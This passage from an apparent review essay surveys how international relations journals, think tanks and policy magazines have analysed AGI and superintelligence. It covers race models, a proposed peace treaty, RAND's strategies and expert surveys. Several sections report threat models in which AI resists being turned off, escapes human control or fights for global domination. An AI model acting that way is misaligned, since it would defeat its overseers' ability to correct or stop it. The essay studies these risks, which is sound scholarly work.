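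They also argue that two benevolent AIs could fight each other. Each might show the other its source code to prove its good intentions, but the code could be fake. If neither can prove that it will cooperate, both have to arm. This is the security dilemma from IR, with AIs in place of states.

Turchin and Denkenberger's main military sources are Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND. They also quote at length from a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, in which two electronic brains take over the American and Soviet arms race. They correctly remark that writers on AI safety had made little use of nuclear strategy, but they draw on little of it beyond Kahn themselves. To argue that a state falling behind in AI might attack while it still can, they cite a book by the chess champion Garry Kasparov rather than IR research on preventive war.

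A specialist would have questioned the move from conflicting goals to weapons. Rivals usually have reason to bargain, as in Fearon's model, because war harms both sides. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a model in which AIs trade for as long as trade brings them more than force would, but they do not try to answer the important question of when force would bring the AIs more than trade.

Step 4 also needed better evidence. A 2017 survey of AGI projects by Seth Baum, which Carayannis and Draper cite, found little sign of military ones. Turchin and Denkenberger say that companies and universities were doing most of the work, but they expect armed forces to take over promising research, as happened with nuclear physics in the 1940s. They also date the competing telephone filings of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray to 7 March 1876, when Bell received his patent, although both men filed on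 14 February. This small error suggests that the paper was lightly checked.

Maurizio Tinnirello's chapter in the same volume does apply an IR theory. It examines AI and global hegemony using offensive realism, which holds that states seek as much power as they can because they can never be certain of one another's intentions. The chapter made a traditional IR argument about superintelligence in a book aimed mainly at computer scientists.

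### A peace treaty for superintelligence

Carayannis and Draper's paper draws on IR more than the other three works do. Carayannis was at George Washington University and Draper at the Center for Global Nonkilling, a peace organization in Honolulu. They think a Universal Global Peace Treaty could reduce both the danger that a state uses a superintelligence to conquer the world and the danger that a superintelligence goes to war on its own behalf.

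Under the treaty, states would promise not to declare war or fight one another, and would take complaints to the United Nations. It would come into force once 40 UN members had ratified it. An optional protocol would commit states to negotiate an end to civil wars, and a separate convention would ban cyberweapons and superintelligence weapons.

Carayannis and Draper borrow a theory from Giovanni Mantilla to explain why states might join a peace treaty. Mantilla studied declassified British and American records on the 1949 Geneva Conventions and found that both governments joined partly out of self-interest and partly because they wanted other countries to see them as civilized. He called this "conforming instrumentalism". Carayannis and Draper expect states to sign a peace treaty for the same reasons.

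Then they apply the theory to the superintelligence itself. They suggest that it might:

- share the values of a peaceful state such as Iceland, which has no army, and resist orders to fight;
- avoid war because it belongs to a community of states and fears their disapproval;
- support the treaty because its own bloc wants to appear morally superior to another.

Even an AI with no loyalty to any state might treat the treaty as evidence of what humanity wants. Carayannis and Draper conclude that the treaty is "likely the only social measure" that could persuade a superintelligence not to fight for global domination.

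The first half of this argument, that a treaty could make states less afraid of one another and so less likely to attack a rival's AI project, is a reasonable subject for an IR journal. Carayannis and Draper support it with Shiping Tang's work on how states reassure one another, including a 2009 article in Security Studies. But a reviewer would have objected that Mantilla explains why two governments joined a treaty, which does not show that a treaty would restrain them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the models for the proposed ban, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Most major powers renounced war as national policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and eleven years later many of them were fighting one another.

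The second half has a more basic problem because its analogy between a machine and a socially conscious state needed its own defence. Governments care about their reputations because their leaders are people who want approval and because other states can punish them. Carayannis and Draper accept Bostrom's view that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, so it might not care about disapproval. A superintelligence strong enough to conquer the world would also have little to fear from punishment.

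Draper posted an earlier version of *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020) as a preprint in April 2020, well before a journal published the paper, and invited comments on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk.

### Citations between the two literatures

The three earlier works made little or no use of research from IR journals. Bostrom's article on openness lists more than 50 references, none of them from an IR journal. Most are on the economics of innovation, and he wrote or co-wrote nine of them. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the race model and Bostrom's article, along with some military history and political science, but nothing from the five leading IR journals.

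Carayannis and Draper cite IR scholarship, including Tang's article, constructivist research on norms, studies of peacekeeping, and Horowitz's 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review. They use Horowitz's article to support the idea that the first state to build AGI could lock in its supremacy, so at least one IR specialist had mentioned that possibility in a refereed journal.

Much less is known about citations in the other direction. EconPapers, an economics database, lists 14 citations of Bostrom's article, but it probably omits most IR journals, so the figure doesn't show whether they cited it. Nobody appears to have published a count of IR journal citations for any of the four works. Researchers could make one fairly easily by searching the reference lists of the five leading journals since 2014.

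In 2026, Rendall and colleagues cited two chapters on AI safety for the dominance claim, one by Turchin and Denkenberger and the other by Tinnirello. They also credited Tinnirello with their point about anarchy giving way to hierarchy. That idea had been in print for about eight years, and they had to take it from a volume on AI safety.

Publishing outside IR journals thus hurt both fields, although nobody can yet measure how much. Writers on AI worked out their own versions of the security dilemma, preventive war and the offence-defence balance without the evidence IR scholars had collected. IR scholars were unlikely to come across a simple model of an AI race that they were well qualified to criticize.

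These authors may never have submitted their work to an IR journal, and none of them seems to have said publicly that one rejected it. Armstrong and colleagues hoped their model would help people plan and regulate AI development, and a journal about AI was a sensible place to reach those people.

The interdisciplinary papers also engaged little with one another. Carayannis and Draper argue that their treaty would help by reducing enmity and increasing openness between countries, but they cite neither the race model, which AI & Society had published six years earlier, nor Bostrom's article on openness. The model supports their claim about enmity, but its results on openness are mixed, because rivals who learn one another's capabilities may take fewer risks if they are on fairly good terms and more if they are bitter enemies.

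## Policy magazines and think tanks as the main outlets since 2023

Bostrom and other early writers on superintelligence wrote mainly for academics and for people already worried about AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, officials wanted to know what more advanced AI would mean for national security. Policy magazines and think tanks could publish answers much faster than refereed journals, and they became the main outlets for strategic writing on AGI.

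### From the first essays to the five problems

Foreign Affairs, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) publishes, was among the first outlets for these arguments. In its September/October 2023 issue, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman warned that developers would probably soon build systems that could improve themselves. In October, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called in the magazine for talks between the United States and China on limiting AI.

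The RAND Corporation, where Brodie and Schelling once worked on nuclear strategy, launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative that December. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd write that RAND does not claim to know whether or when AGI will arrive. They treat AGI as technically credible because assuming otherwise would leave the United States without ideas if it did arrive.

In February 2025 Mitre and Predd published a list of five problems that AGI might cause. Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March. As Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes them, they are:

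1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change what makes states powerful, for example by helping forces that search for targets more than forces that hide.
3. Empowered nonexperts. AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
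4. Artificial entities. AGI might act in the world against its makers' intentions and, in the extreme case, resist humans who try to turn it off.
5. Instability. A race to AGI might lead to war, even if states only believe that the winner would gain an advantage.

The list includes both the claim that AGI could give a country dominance ("wonder weapons") and the claim that humans could lose control of it ("artificial entities"). The item on systemic shifts is closest to existing IR research. Mitre takes the idea that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it from a 2010 book by Michael Horowitz on how military innovations spread.

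Mitre asked the senators to imagine an AI laboratory announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans in the field. He did not estimate how likely this was. Apart from his own paper with Predd, he cited a magazine article, Horowitz's book and earlier Senate testimony by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That is normal for testimony, which RAND does not count as a research publication, but it would not be enough for a journal article.

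### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal for mutual sabotage in the same month as Mitre's testimony. In a July *Foreign Affairs* article, Mitre and Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, described five separate AI races between the United States and China. That summer, two more RAND researchers, Chorev and Predd (2025), argued in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published on the magazine's website, that Washington should plan for AI crises whether or not officials expect rapid progress. They pointed out that policymakers had foreseen many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had mostly failed to plan for the worst forms they could take.

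RAND and Perry World House published a volume on the AGI race by Sarah Kreps and colleagues in September 2025. It includes chapters by Fearon on nuclear deterrence and Mueller on preventive attacks, and its contributors disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to neglect safety. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027.

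In another chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control would fail for AI. Inspectors can tell a missile from a power station, but military and civilian AI may use the same software on the same chips, so verification would expose a state's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of rich markets.

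In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller advised the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces.

In July 2026, Brands brought the debate into a university press book, the Johns Hopkins University Press collection *Geopolitics of AI*. Alnajar, who reviewed it for the Journal of Peace Research, quotes Brands's thesis that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Other contributors cast doubt on this thesis. Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase any advantage of being first. In the opening chapter, *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that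 even a leading state will depend on foreign resources and partners, which will make it hard to turn an AI lead into dominance.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in August. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and considers five ways it could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control, and political upheaval. In each case, a state would have to use AGI at a reasonable cost, and sometimes it might fail. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. It still advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

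RAND published a strategy for superintelligence in September 2026. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarizes RAND's seven possible strategies and the uncertainties that should determine the choice among them in the newsletter *Import AI 473*. The table pairs each strategy with an assumption it depends on.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
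| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | One state can gain and keep a decisive advantage |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Rivals can cooperate, and humans can live with advanced AI |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test AI and prepare for accidents | Humans can live with advanced AI |
| Moratorium | Seek a verified worldwide halt above set limits | States can restrain themselves |
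| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and stop foreign projects, by force if necessary | A state can suppress its rivals' projects |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sufficient settlements protected from AI | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development | Restricting AI is more dangerous than building it |

Because nobody knows which assumptions are true, RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy that keeps as many options open as possible. It would require spending on AI safety, ways to monitor foreign AI, reform of the security agencies and emergency plans. Clark stresses that this would be expensive. Some options also undermine others, since China would be less willing to develop AI jointly with a country preparing to destroy Chinese projects.

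Fearon, CNAS, and Ahmed and Chorev all doubt the dominance claim, and RAND treats it as an open question in its strategy. All of them agree that governments should plan for AGI.

### How a commissioned paper differs from a refereed article

The 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues gives the most detail about how its papers were published. The comparison below covers that process and the procedure at International Security, the leading journal closest to government.

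| Step | International Security | RAND and Perry World House volume |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Authors choose; editors rarely seek particular topics | The two institutions choose |
| Choice of author | Anyone may submit, without a name on the manuscript | The institutions invite experts |
| First screening | Editors reject unsuitable manuscripts | The invitation does most of this work |
| Outside review | Two or three anonymous reviewers | None described; RAND refers to its general quality-assurance process |
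| Changes to the text | Editors may require a major revision and still reject the article | Editors checked spelling, edited lightly, and left papers "otherwise presented as submitted" |
| Time | About eight to ten months without a revision | Not stated |
| Money | Mainly an endowment and a university | RAND's operating income and gifts to the AGI initiative |

The lack of outside reviewers matters most, because an editor who has invited a well-known scholar will find it more awkward to reject the paper than an anonymous reviewer would. RAND's quality-assurance process may have included criticism of drafts, and the editors thank five people for their support, but they do not say whether anyone could have blocked a chapter.

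The editors also let each author define AGI, racing and stability in their own way. A journal reviewer would probably have objected, because Kreps and Brundage can only disagree about the effects of a fast race if they mean the same thing by "race". The reviewer would also have asked Brundage to defend the 2027 date.

RAND promises different amounts of checking for its other formats. It describes the series that carried the Rideout strategy as perspectives on timely policy issues. Its AGI newsletter on Substack, which Mitre and Predd call an experiment, is meant to share ideas and hypotheses quickly. In one essay there, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative to mutual sabotage, invites readers to comment, and then includes a summary of his argument that he asked ChatGPT to write.

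University presses normally send book manuscripts to outside readers, so the Brands collection may have had more scrutiny than a think-tank paper. Its standards of evidence still differ from a journal's. For example, Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play strategic scenarios against one another. Even models with information about the risk of escalation could drift towards conflict. He calls this evidence anecdotal because he used few scenarios and models. A reviewer at *International Organization* would have wanted many repetitions and a comparison with human players.

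### The same scholars in different outlets

Many of the authors are established IR scholars who have published in the leading journals. Fearon published the bargaining model of war in International Organization. Vaynman and Volpe's article on dual-use technology was among that journal's most downloaded in 2023. Jacquelyn Schneider, who contributed a chapter to the Brands collection, was lead author on the same journal's popular wargame study of hacking and nuclear stability. Kahl has published in International Security. Horowitz, who helped edit the RAND volume, wrote the 2018 article in the Texas National Security Review that raised the possibility of a lasting lead in AGI.

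These scholars know how to get through refereeing, so incentives probably explain where they published on AGI better than inability does. A journal that accepts 5 to 11 percent of manuscripts will probably reject a submission after a long wait, whereas an invited article is almost certain to be published where officials will see it. Invited authors can also speculate about a technology that does not exist yet. Senior professors, unlike scholars still seeking tenure, risk little by writing something that counts for little in an academic career. This explanation is an inference from how the profession works, because none of these authors seems to have explained the choice publicly.

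Even work in an academic format has gone to think tanks. RAND published Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic model of a race to AGI that a journal's reviewers could check line by line. The paper finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

Invitations also limit who takes part, because a commissioning editor has to already know the author, whereas anonymous review lets an unknown scholar in Delhi compete, at least in principle, with a Harvard professor. Alnajar finds no Chinese or Indian contributor in the Brands collection, and none from the wider Global South, although much of the book is about competition with China.

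### Donors and their interests

RAND pays for its AGI initiative partly from its own income and partly from gifts made or recommended by eight donors, including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. Several of them also fund research on AI safety. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. He also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

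RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and the disagreement among its publications is consistent with this. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which had similar philanthropic funding, rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI. It argues that the United States should instead prepare for a "diffusion marathon", a long contest to spread AI through the economy. A donor who wanted to promote fear of AGI would also have had little reason to welcome Fearon's chapter.

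Politico reported in December 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The article is evidence of access to government, but it does not show that anyone altered a finding. Donors can still affect research without changing its conclusions, by choosing which questions to fund. RAND might have published far less on AGI without these gifts, and readers who see dozens of reports on a subject may take their number as a sign of its importance.

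AI companies have a more direct interest. OpenAI published its own paper on international security in February 2026, for which Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures. They present AI laboratories as an important source of the technical information governments need. Their sample of widely cited works consists of two RAND publications, a popular book by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, two online essays and "Superintelligence Strategy", with no articles from refereed journals.

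### What the audience believes

Two surveys in 2026 asked people who read, use or write this kind of analysis. Neither was a random sample.

| | CFR | Institute for Security and Technology (IST) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 April to 16 June 2026 | 30 April to 15 July 2026 |
| Responses | 362, of which 237 were complete | 111, from 350 invitations |
| Recruitment | CFR members and partner institutes abroad | Professional networks and referrals |
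| Location | 84% in North America | All in the United States |
| Background | 28% in IR or security studies, 17% in AI research | 87% current or former US government |
| Funder | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Future of Life Institute |

Brandt and Segal published the CFR results on 30 July in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents used a slider to estimate how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected two or three and 54 percent expected dozens, with few answers in between. A lasting lead is easier to imagine with two or three actors than with dozens, so the experts are split on a question the dominance claim depends on. More than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and 75 percent expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states.

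The even split partly reflects the respondents' ages. People aged 65 or older made up 41 percent of those who gave their age, and only 32 percent of them expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. If the oldest group had been a fifth of the sample and the two middle groups equal in size, 52 percent would have expected concentration.

The questions in CFR's survey, *AI and the Next Global Order*, are about "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced AI of the time, whatever it can do. None is directly about AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is impossible could answer them all.

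In IST's survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 63 percent of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later. The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. One in four saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050.

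Seventy-two percent of respondents placed misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats to national security, compared with 39 percent for humans gradually handing over control to AI. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped design the survey, told IST that it had previously found this group very difficult to reach. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people with a strong interest in AI risk. Eighty-five percent of the respondents work on AI risks or opportunities, and people who take AGI seriously were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions, even with a $150 payment. If all 111 respondents answered the question about AGI, about 70 expected it by 2032. That is a fifth of the 350 people invited, and the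 views of those who did not respond are unknown.

The funder also had a cause to promote, and an official of the Future of Life Institute called the results a "wake up call" in the press release. IST's authors say they alone are responsible for the analysis.

### Speed against scrutiny

Publishing quickly is an advantage when the subject changes every few months. In the CFR article *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, McGuire reported that a leading model could complete, with 50 percent reliability, software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Two years earlier, models could complete only two-minute tasks at that reliability. If progress continued at that pace, the five-hour figure would be out of date before a journal could publish it. IST published its survey seven weeks after collecting the last response.

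The same survey shows the drawback. Sixty-one percent of the respondents who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues later write that most respondents think the risk exceeds that level, which does not follow, because someone who answered 5 percent to both questions counts towards the 61 percent. IST makes a worse mistake in its press release, stating that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, when 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave.

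An IR reviewer would also have noticed errors in the references. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call Robert Jervis's 1976 book on misperception an article, and their footnote for a claim by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe instead cites an article by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. These errors do not affect the results, but they suggest that no specialist checked the text closely.

Public criticism after publication can partly substitute for peer review. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected to the plan for mutual sabotage, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and a co-author replied to their critics. Mazarr then argued that the plan was based on a misunderstanding of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate and not on repeated threats to strike first.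 This exchange was faster than any in a quarterly journal. Fearon also answered the list of five problems within seven months, while an article submitted to International Security in February 2025 would have come out in October at the earliest.

Officials may act on a paper before its critics reply. The Senate heard the five problems a month after RAND published them. The critics also tend to come from the same small circle as the writers they criticize. Mitre, Predd, Chorev, Mazarr and Mueller each wrote or co-wrote at least two of the works described here, and CFR and RAND ran a joint crisis exercise on frontier AI in 2026. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was one of the people OpenAI interviewed and co-wrote the foreword to the IST survey. An official who reads five reports may therefore be hearing from far fewer than five independent groups. Outsiders also publish objections.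 *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, disputes the idea of a race between two superpowers. But no editor requires people writing later strategies to answer such objections.

Weak scrutiny matters more when readers can't check the claims themselves, and several of IST's respondents doubted that they could. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and others complained that the government depends on the AI industry for expertise.

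Think tanks could add outside review without becoming as slow as journals. At Security Studies, the median wait for a first decision on reviewed manuscripts is 75 days, and at International Security most of the delay comes after acceptance. A think tank that sent each major AGI paper to two outside specialists, one in IR and one in AI, might therefore publish two or three months later.

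## Arguments that assume AGI without predicting it

An IR reviewer would probably object to any paper whose conclusions depend on a date for AGI. Authors can avoid this objection with a conditional argument, in which they argue what would follow if AGI arrived without predicting whether or when it will. CNAS did this in its 2026 report on the United States and China, and several scholars of international security have done so in short essays.

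### How a conditional argument works

The argument usually has four steps:

1. Suppose that a state has AGI.
2. Past research shows what happens when one side has an advantage of this kind.
3. Nothing about AGI stops those findings from applying.
4. Therefore AGI would have certain effects on war, deterrence or cooperation.

The author only supposes step 1, so a reviewer cannot reject the paper for lack of evidence that AGI is coming. Step 2 is ordinary IR scholarship. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which authors often leave unstated.

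Bennett and Lind's study of a North Korean collapse, in *International Security*, has the same form. Step 3 was easy for them because they had little reason to think that past stabilization missions would be irrelevant to North Korea.

Some writers on AGI reject step 3 outright. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AGI within a decade and argues that conventional strategic frameworks cannot contain or manage it. The article opens with a story in which American and Chinese AGIs destroy each other in 2030, along with nearly all advanced technology. A reviewer would question the date, but removing it would not resolve whether existing theories would still apply, since theories drawn from human wars would be of little use if AGI made war incomprehensible to humans. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh making a similar point, that a superintelligence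 would have powers "traditionally ascribed to gods and God".

A conditional argument can also test whether someone else's position is consistent. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing would increase the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Readers can check this reasoning even if they think superintelligence is impossible.

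### Weisiger on the limits of genius and speed

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) is one of the clearest examples of an argument that assumes AGI without predicting it. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it for the university's Perry World House in November 2025. He says he is "not equipped to speak with confidence" about how likely AGI is to arrive soon, then asks how much two advantages, better decisions and faster ones, would matter in war.

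His argument against the claim that AGI would make better decisions starts from game theory. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route and the defender can guard only one. The attack has an 80 percent chance of success on the unguarded route and a 20 percent chance on the guarded one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker's chance of success is 50 percent on either route, however clever the attacker is.

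This limits how much AGI could help as a military commander, but AGI might also design better weapons. If new weapons raised the two chances to 95 and 70 percent, the attacker would succeed about 83 percent of the time against the same coin toss.

Weisiger's main historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they also took an enormous risk. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have surrounded the attackers. Weisiger argues that AGI might have found the best available gamble, but that the gamble could still have failed.

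He considers cyberattacks the most likely exception, but notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and did not disable Ukrainian society. He also says AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap, although Stuxnet crossed one.

Speed would help more on the battlefield, for example by coordinating swarms of drones that overwhelm local defences. Weisiger gives three reasons to expect limited gains:

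- **Countermeasures.** In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and netting. An enemy would concentrate on whatever system gave AGI its advantage.
- **Supply.** Modern firepower destroys equipment quickly, so an army using AGI could fight only as fast as factories replaced its losses.
- **Earlier AI.** Less capable AI would already provide many of the benefits of speed, which leaves less for AGI to add.

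Even a decisive victory might not bring political control. The United States had enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose its preferred governments. Weisiger doubts that any propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests, and he thinks suspicion of AGI propaganda might harden resistance to an occupier.

He concludes that first-mover advantages would be smaller than many people expect. Leaders who agreed with him would have less reason to race, keep their work secret or attack a rival's project. He thinks military AI would destabilize politics only if leaders believed larger claims about it, and Mueller makes a similar argument in the RAND volume.

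The point about occupation is the best supported, because in both wars the United States had the overwhelming military superiority assumed in the dominance claim. The point is weaker against a system far better than humans at persuasion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, "AI systems out-persuade expert humans".

The nuclear part of the essay is weaker because Weisiger assumes the answer to the disputed question. He says a disarming strike is almost impossible to imagine in a world where hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. But proponents of the dominance claim say AGI would change this, and Weisiger himself lists a technology that reveals an enemy's arsenal among the proposed "wonder weapons".

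He also makes a forecast about what AGI itself will be like. Today's AI solves hard problems but fails at easy ones, so he expects a military AGI to have blind spots that enemies could exploit, especially when first deployed. That may be right, but IR scholars have no special expertise in predicting what AGI will be like.

### Dumbacher on AGI as an information technology

Weisiger reasons from general features of war, while Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, asks which earlier inventions AGI most resembles. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay Perry World House published on the same day, Dumbacher (2025) classifies AGI as an information technology. Like the internet, it would be "non-kinetic", meaning it would have no physical military effect until someone connected it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a water plant.

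Dumbacher then compares how states have controlled the two kinds of technology. The table gives a selection of her examples.

| Technology | Kind | Main international controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports and confidence-building measures |
| Radio spectrum | Non-kinetic | Regulations and the International Telecommunication Union |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |
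| Chemical weapons | Kinetic | A binding convention and an organization that investigates violations |
| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards and bilateral arms control |
| Autonomous weapons | Kinetic | A political declaration |

She infers that states would probably control AGI weakly, through norms and technical standards. Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can see and count. Harm from information technologies is also harder to see, so leaders feel less pressure to give up a national advantage.

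Her expectations of harm follow from the same classification. She thinks AGI could spread instructions for making weapons, deceive a president's advisers with faked evidence, or introduce opaque analysis into nuclear early-warning systems. She accepts that AGI could cause strategic surprise, but only once armed forces had built it into their capabilities.

Autonomous weapons, one of her own examples, are kinetic, yet states have agreed only on a declaration about them. The difficulty of inspecting software, which Vaynman and Volpe emphasize, would explain this better than the distinction between kinetic and non-kinetic technology.

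The classification also assumes that people decide where to connect AGI and connect it themselves. That is plausible for a system about as capable as a human expert, but less so for a superintelligence that designs weapons, runs robot factories or escapes its makers' control. Dumbacher writes that "limited AGI applications" are unlikely to prompt new kinds of international control, but that conclusion depends largely on the applications being limited.

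### What refereed journals have published since 2023

Perry World House's essays are much shorter than journal articles. No research article published since 2023 in the five leading IR journals appears to mention AGI or superintelligence in its title or abstract, though only an issue-by-issue count could confirm this.

The journals publish research on AI, including two articles in the winter 2025/26 issue of International Security. One of them, "Deception and Detection", argues that AI helps cyber defence more than offence. If this were also true of AGI, a cyberattack that disables a rival's nuclear forces would be less plausible, but the finding might not apply to a much more capable system.

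The other article, Brenner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not end strategic surprise. Intelligence agencies often lack the necessary data because they cannot collect it, the law or classification rules keep it from them, or an enemy's AI has faked it. Leaders may also misread or politicize good information. Brenner adds that nobody can rely on AI for judgment.

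A conditional argument could address which of these limits would remain with AGI. Missing data would still be a problem, since intelligence cannot replace a fact nobody has recorded, although AGI might infer more from the data available. The limit on judgment is less likely to remain, because an AI that matched capable humans at most cognitive tasks would presumably match them at many kinds of judgment too.

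Other refereed IR journals have published work closer to the subject. Sticher's essay *War and peace in the age of AI*, in the British Journal of Politics and International Relations, starts from the shift from narrow AI to "more capable general-purpose models". She thinks the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler change already under way. Despite the attention to disinformation, she expects leaders to have better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions, which would change how states deal with one another.

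In Fearon's bargaining model, better information should prevent some wars. Brenner's points about missing and faked data are reasons to doubt that leaders will learn as much as Sticher expects. Sticher's abstract does not mention AGI and calls the piece a "reflective essay" that ends with a research agenda. The essay is evidence that a refereed journal will publish broad claims about where AI is heading, but not that such a journal has accepted an argument about AGI.

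*AI and the Decision to Go to War* (Erskine and Miller 2024), the introduction to a special issue of the Australian Journal of International Affairs, calls the spread of AI into decisions about war inevitable and likely to happen soon. This forecast is easier for IR scholars to accept than one about AGI, because it concerns governments adopting a tool. Twelve articles in the issue examine the risks and benefits. Miller is a long-serving editor of International Security, so at least one person with influence at a leading journal takes future AI seriously. In January 2026, he and Erskine introduced a second collection on the same theme, *Computer says, "war"*, in a Cambridge journal on AI law and governance. Erskine's article on machines as agents, in the Review of International Studies, sets existential threats aside.

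The nearest research article may be Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the European Journal of International Relations. It studies the atomic bomb to explain how societies adopt a technology that could destroy them and then cannot give it up. Rendall explains in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, that leaders disagreed at first about whether the bomb threatened humanity's survival. By the time more people recognized the danger, states had organized their security around the bomb, which made it hard to give up.

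Rendall's other explanation is that each generation can find nuclear deterrence an attractive gamble because most of the danger falls on later ones. Nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were 1 percent a year, a leader with a four-year term would face a risk of about 4 percent, but the risk over a century would be 63 percent.

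In the post, Rendall says the same logic "possibly" applies to AI. Many writers think the danger from superintelligence ends once developers give it the right aims. Rendall replies that this work may be slow and incomplete, and that success may not last. The article gives reviewers a documented historical case to judge, so they can find it valuable without accepting a forecast about AI.

Research on technology in general can also inform the AGI debate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on why self-interest might lead states to halt work on superintelligence, cites a November 2024 Journal of Conflict Resolution article on "international technology races". It also cites a 1971 International Studies Quarterly article on the games of Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

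| Kind of publication | Author and journal | Closest approach to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Research article | Brenner, International Security | Limits on AI's data and judgment |
| Research article | Rendall, European Journal of International Relations | A possible extension from nuclear weapons to AI |
| Essay | Sticher, British Journal of Politics and International Relations | General-purpose AI models |
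| Introduction to a special issue | Erskine and Miller, Australian Journal of International Affairs | AI's growing part in decisions to go to war |
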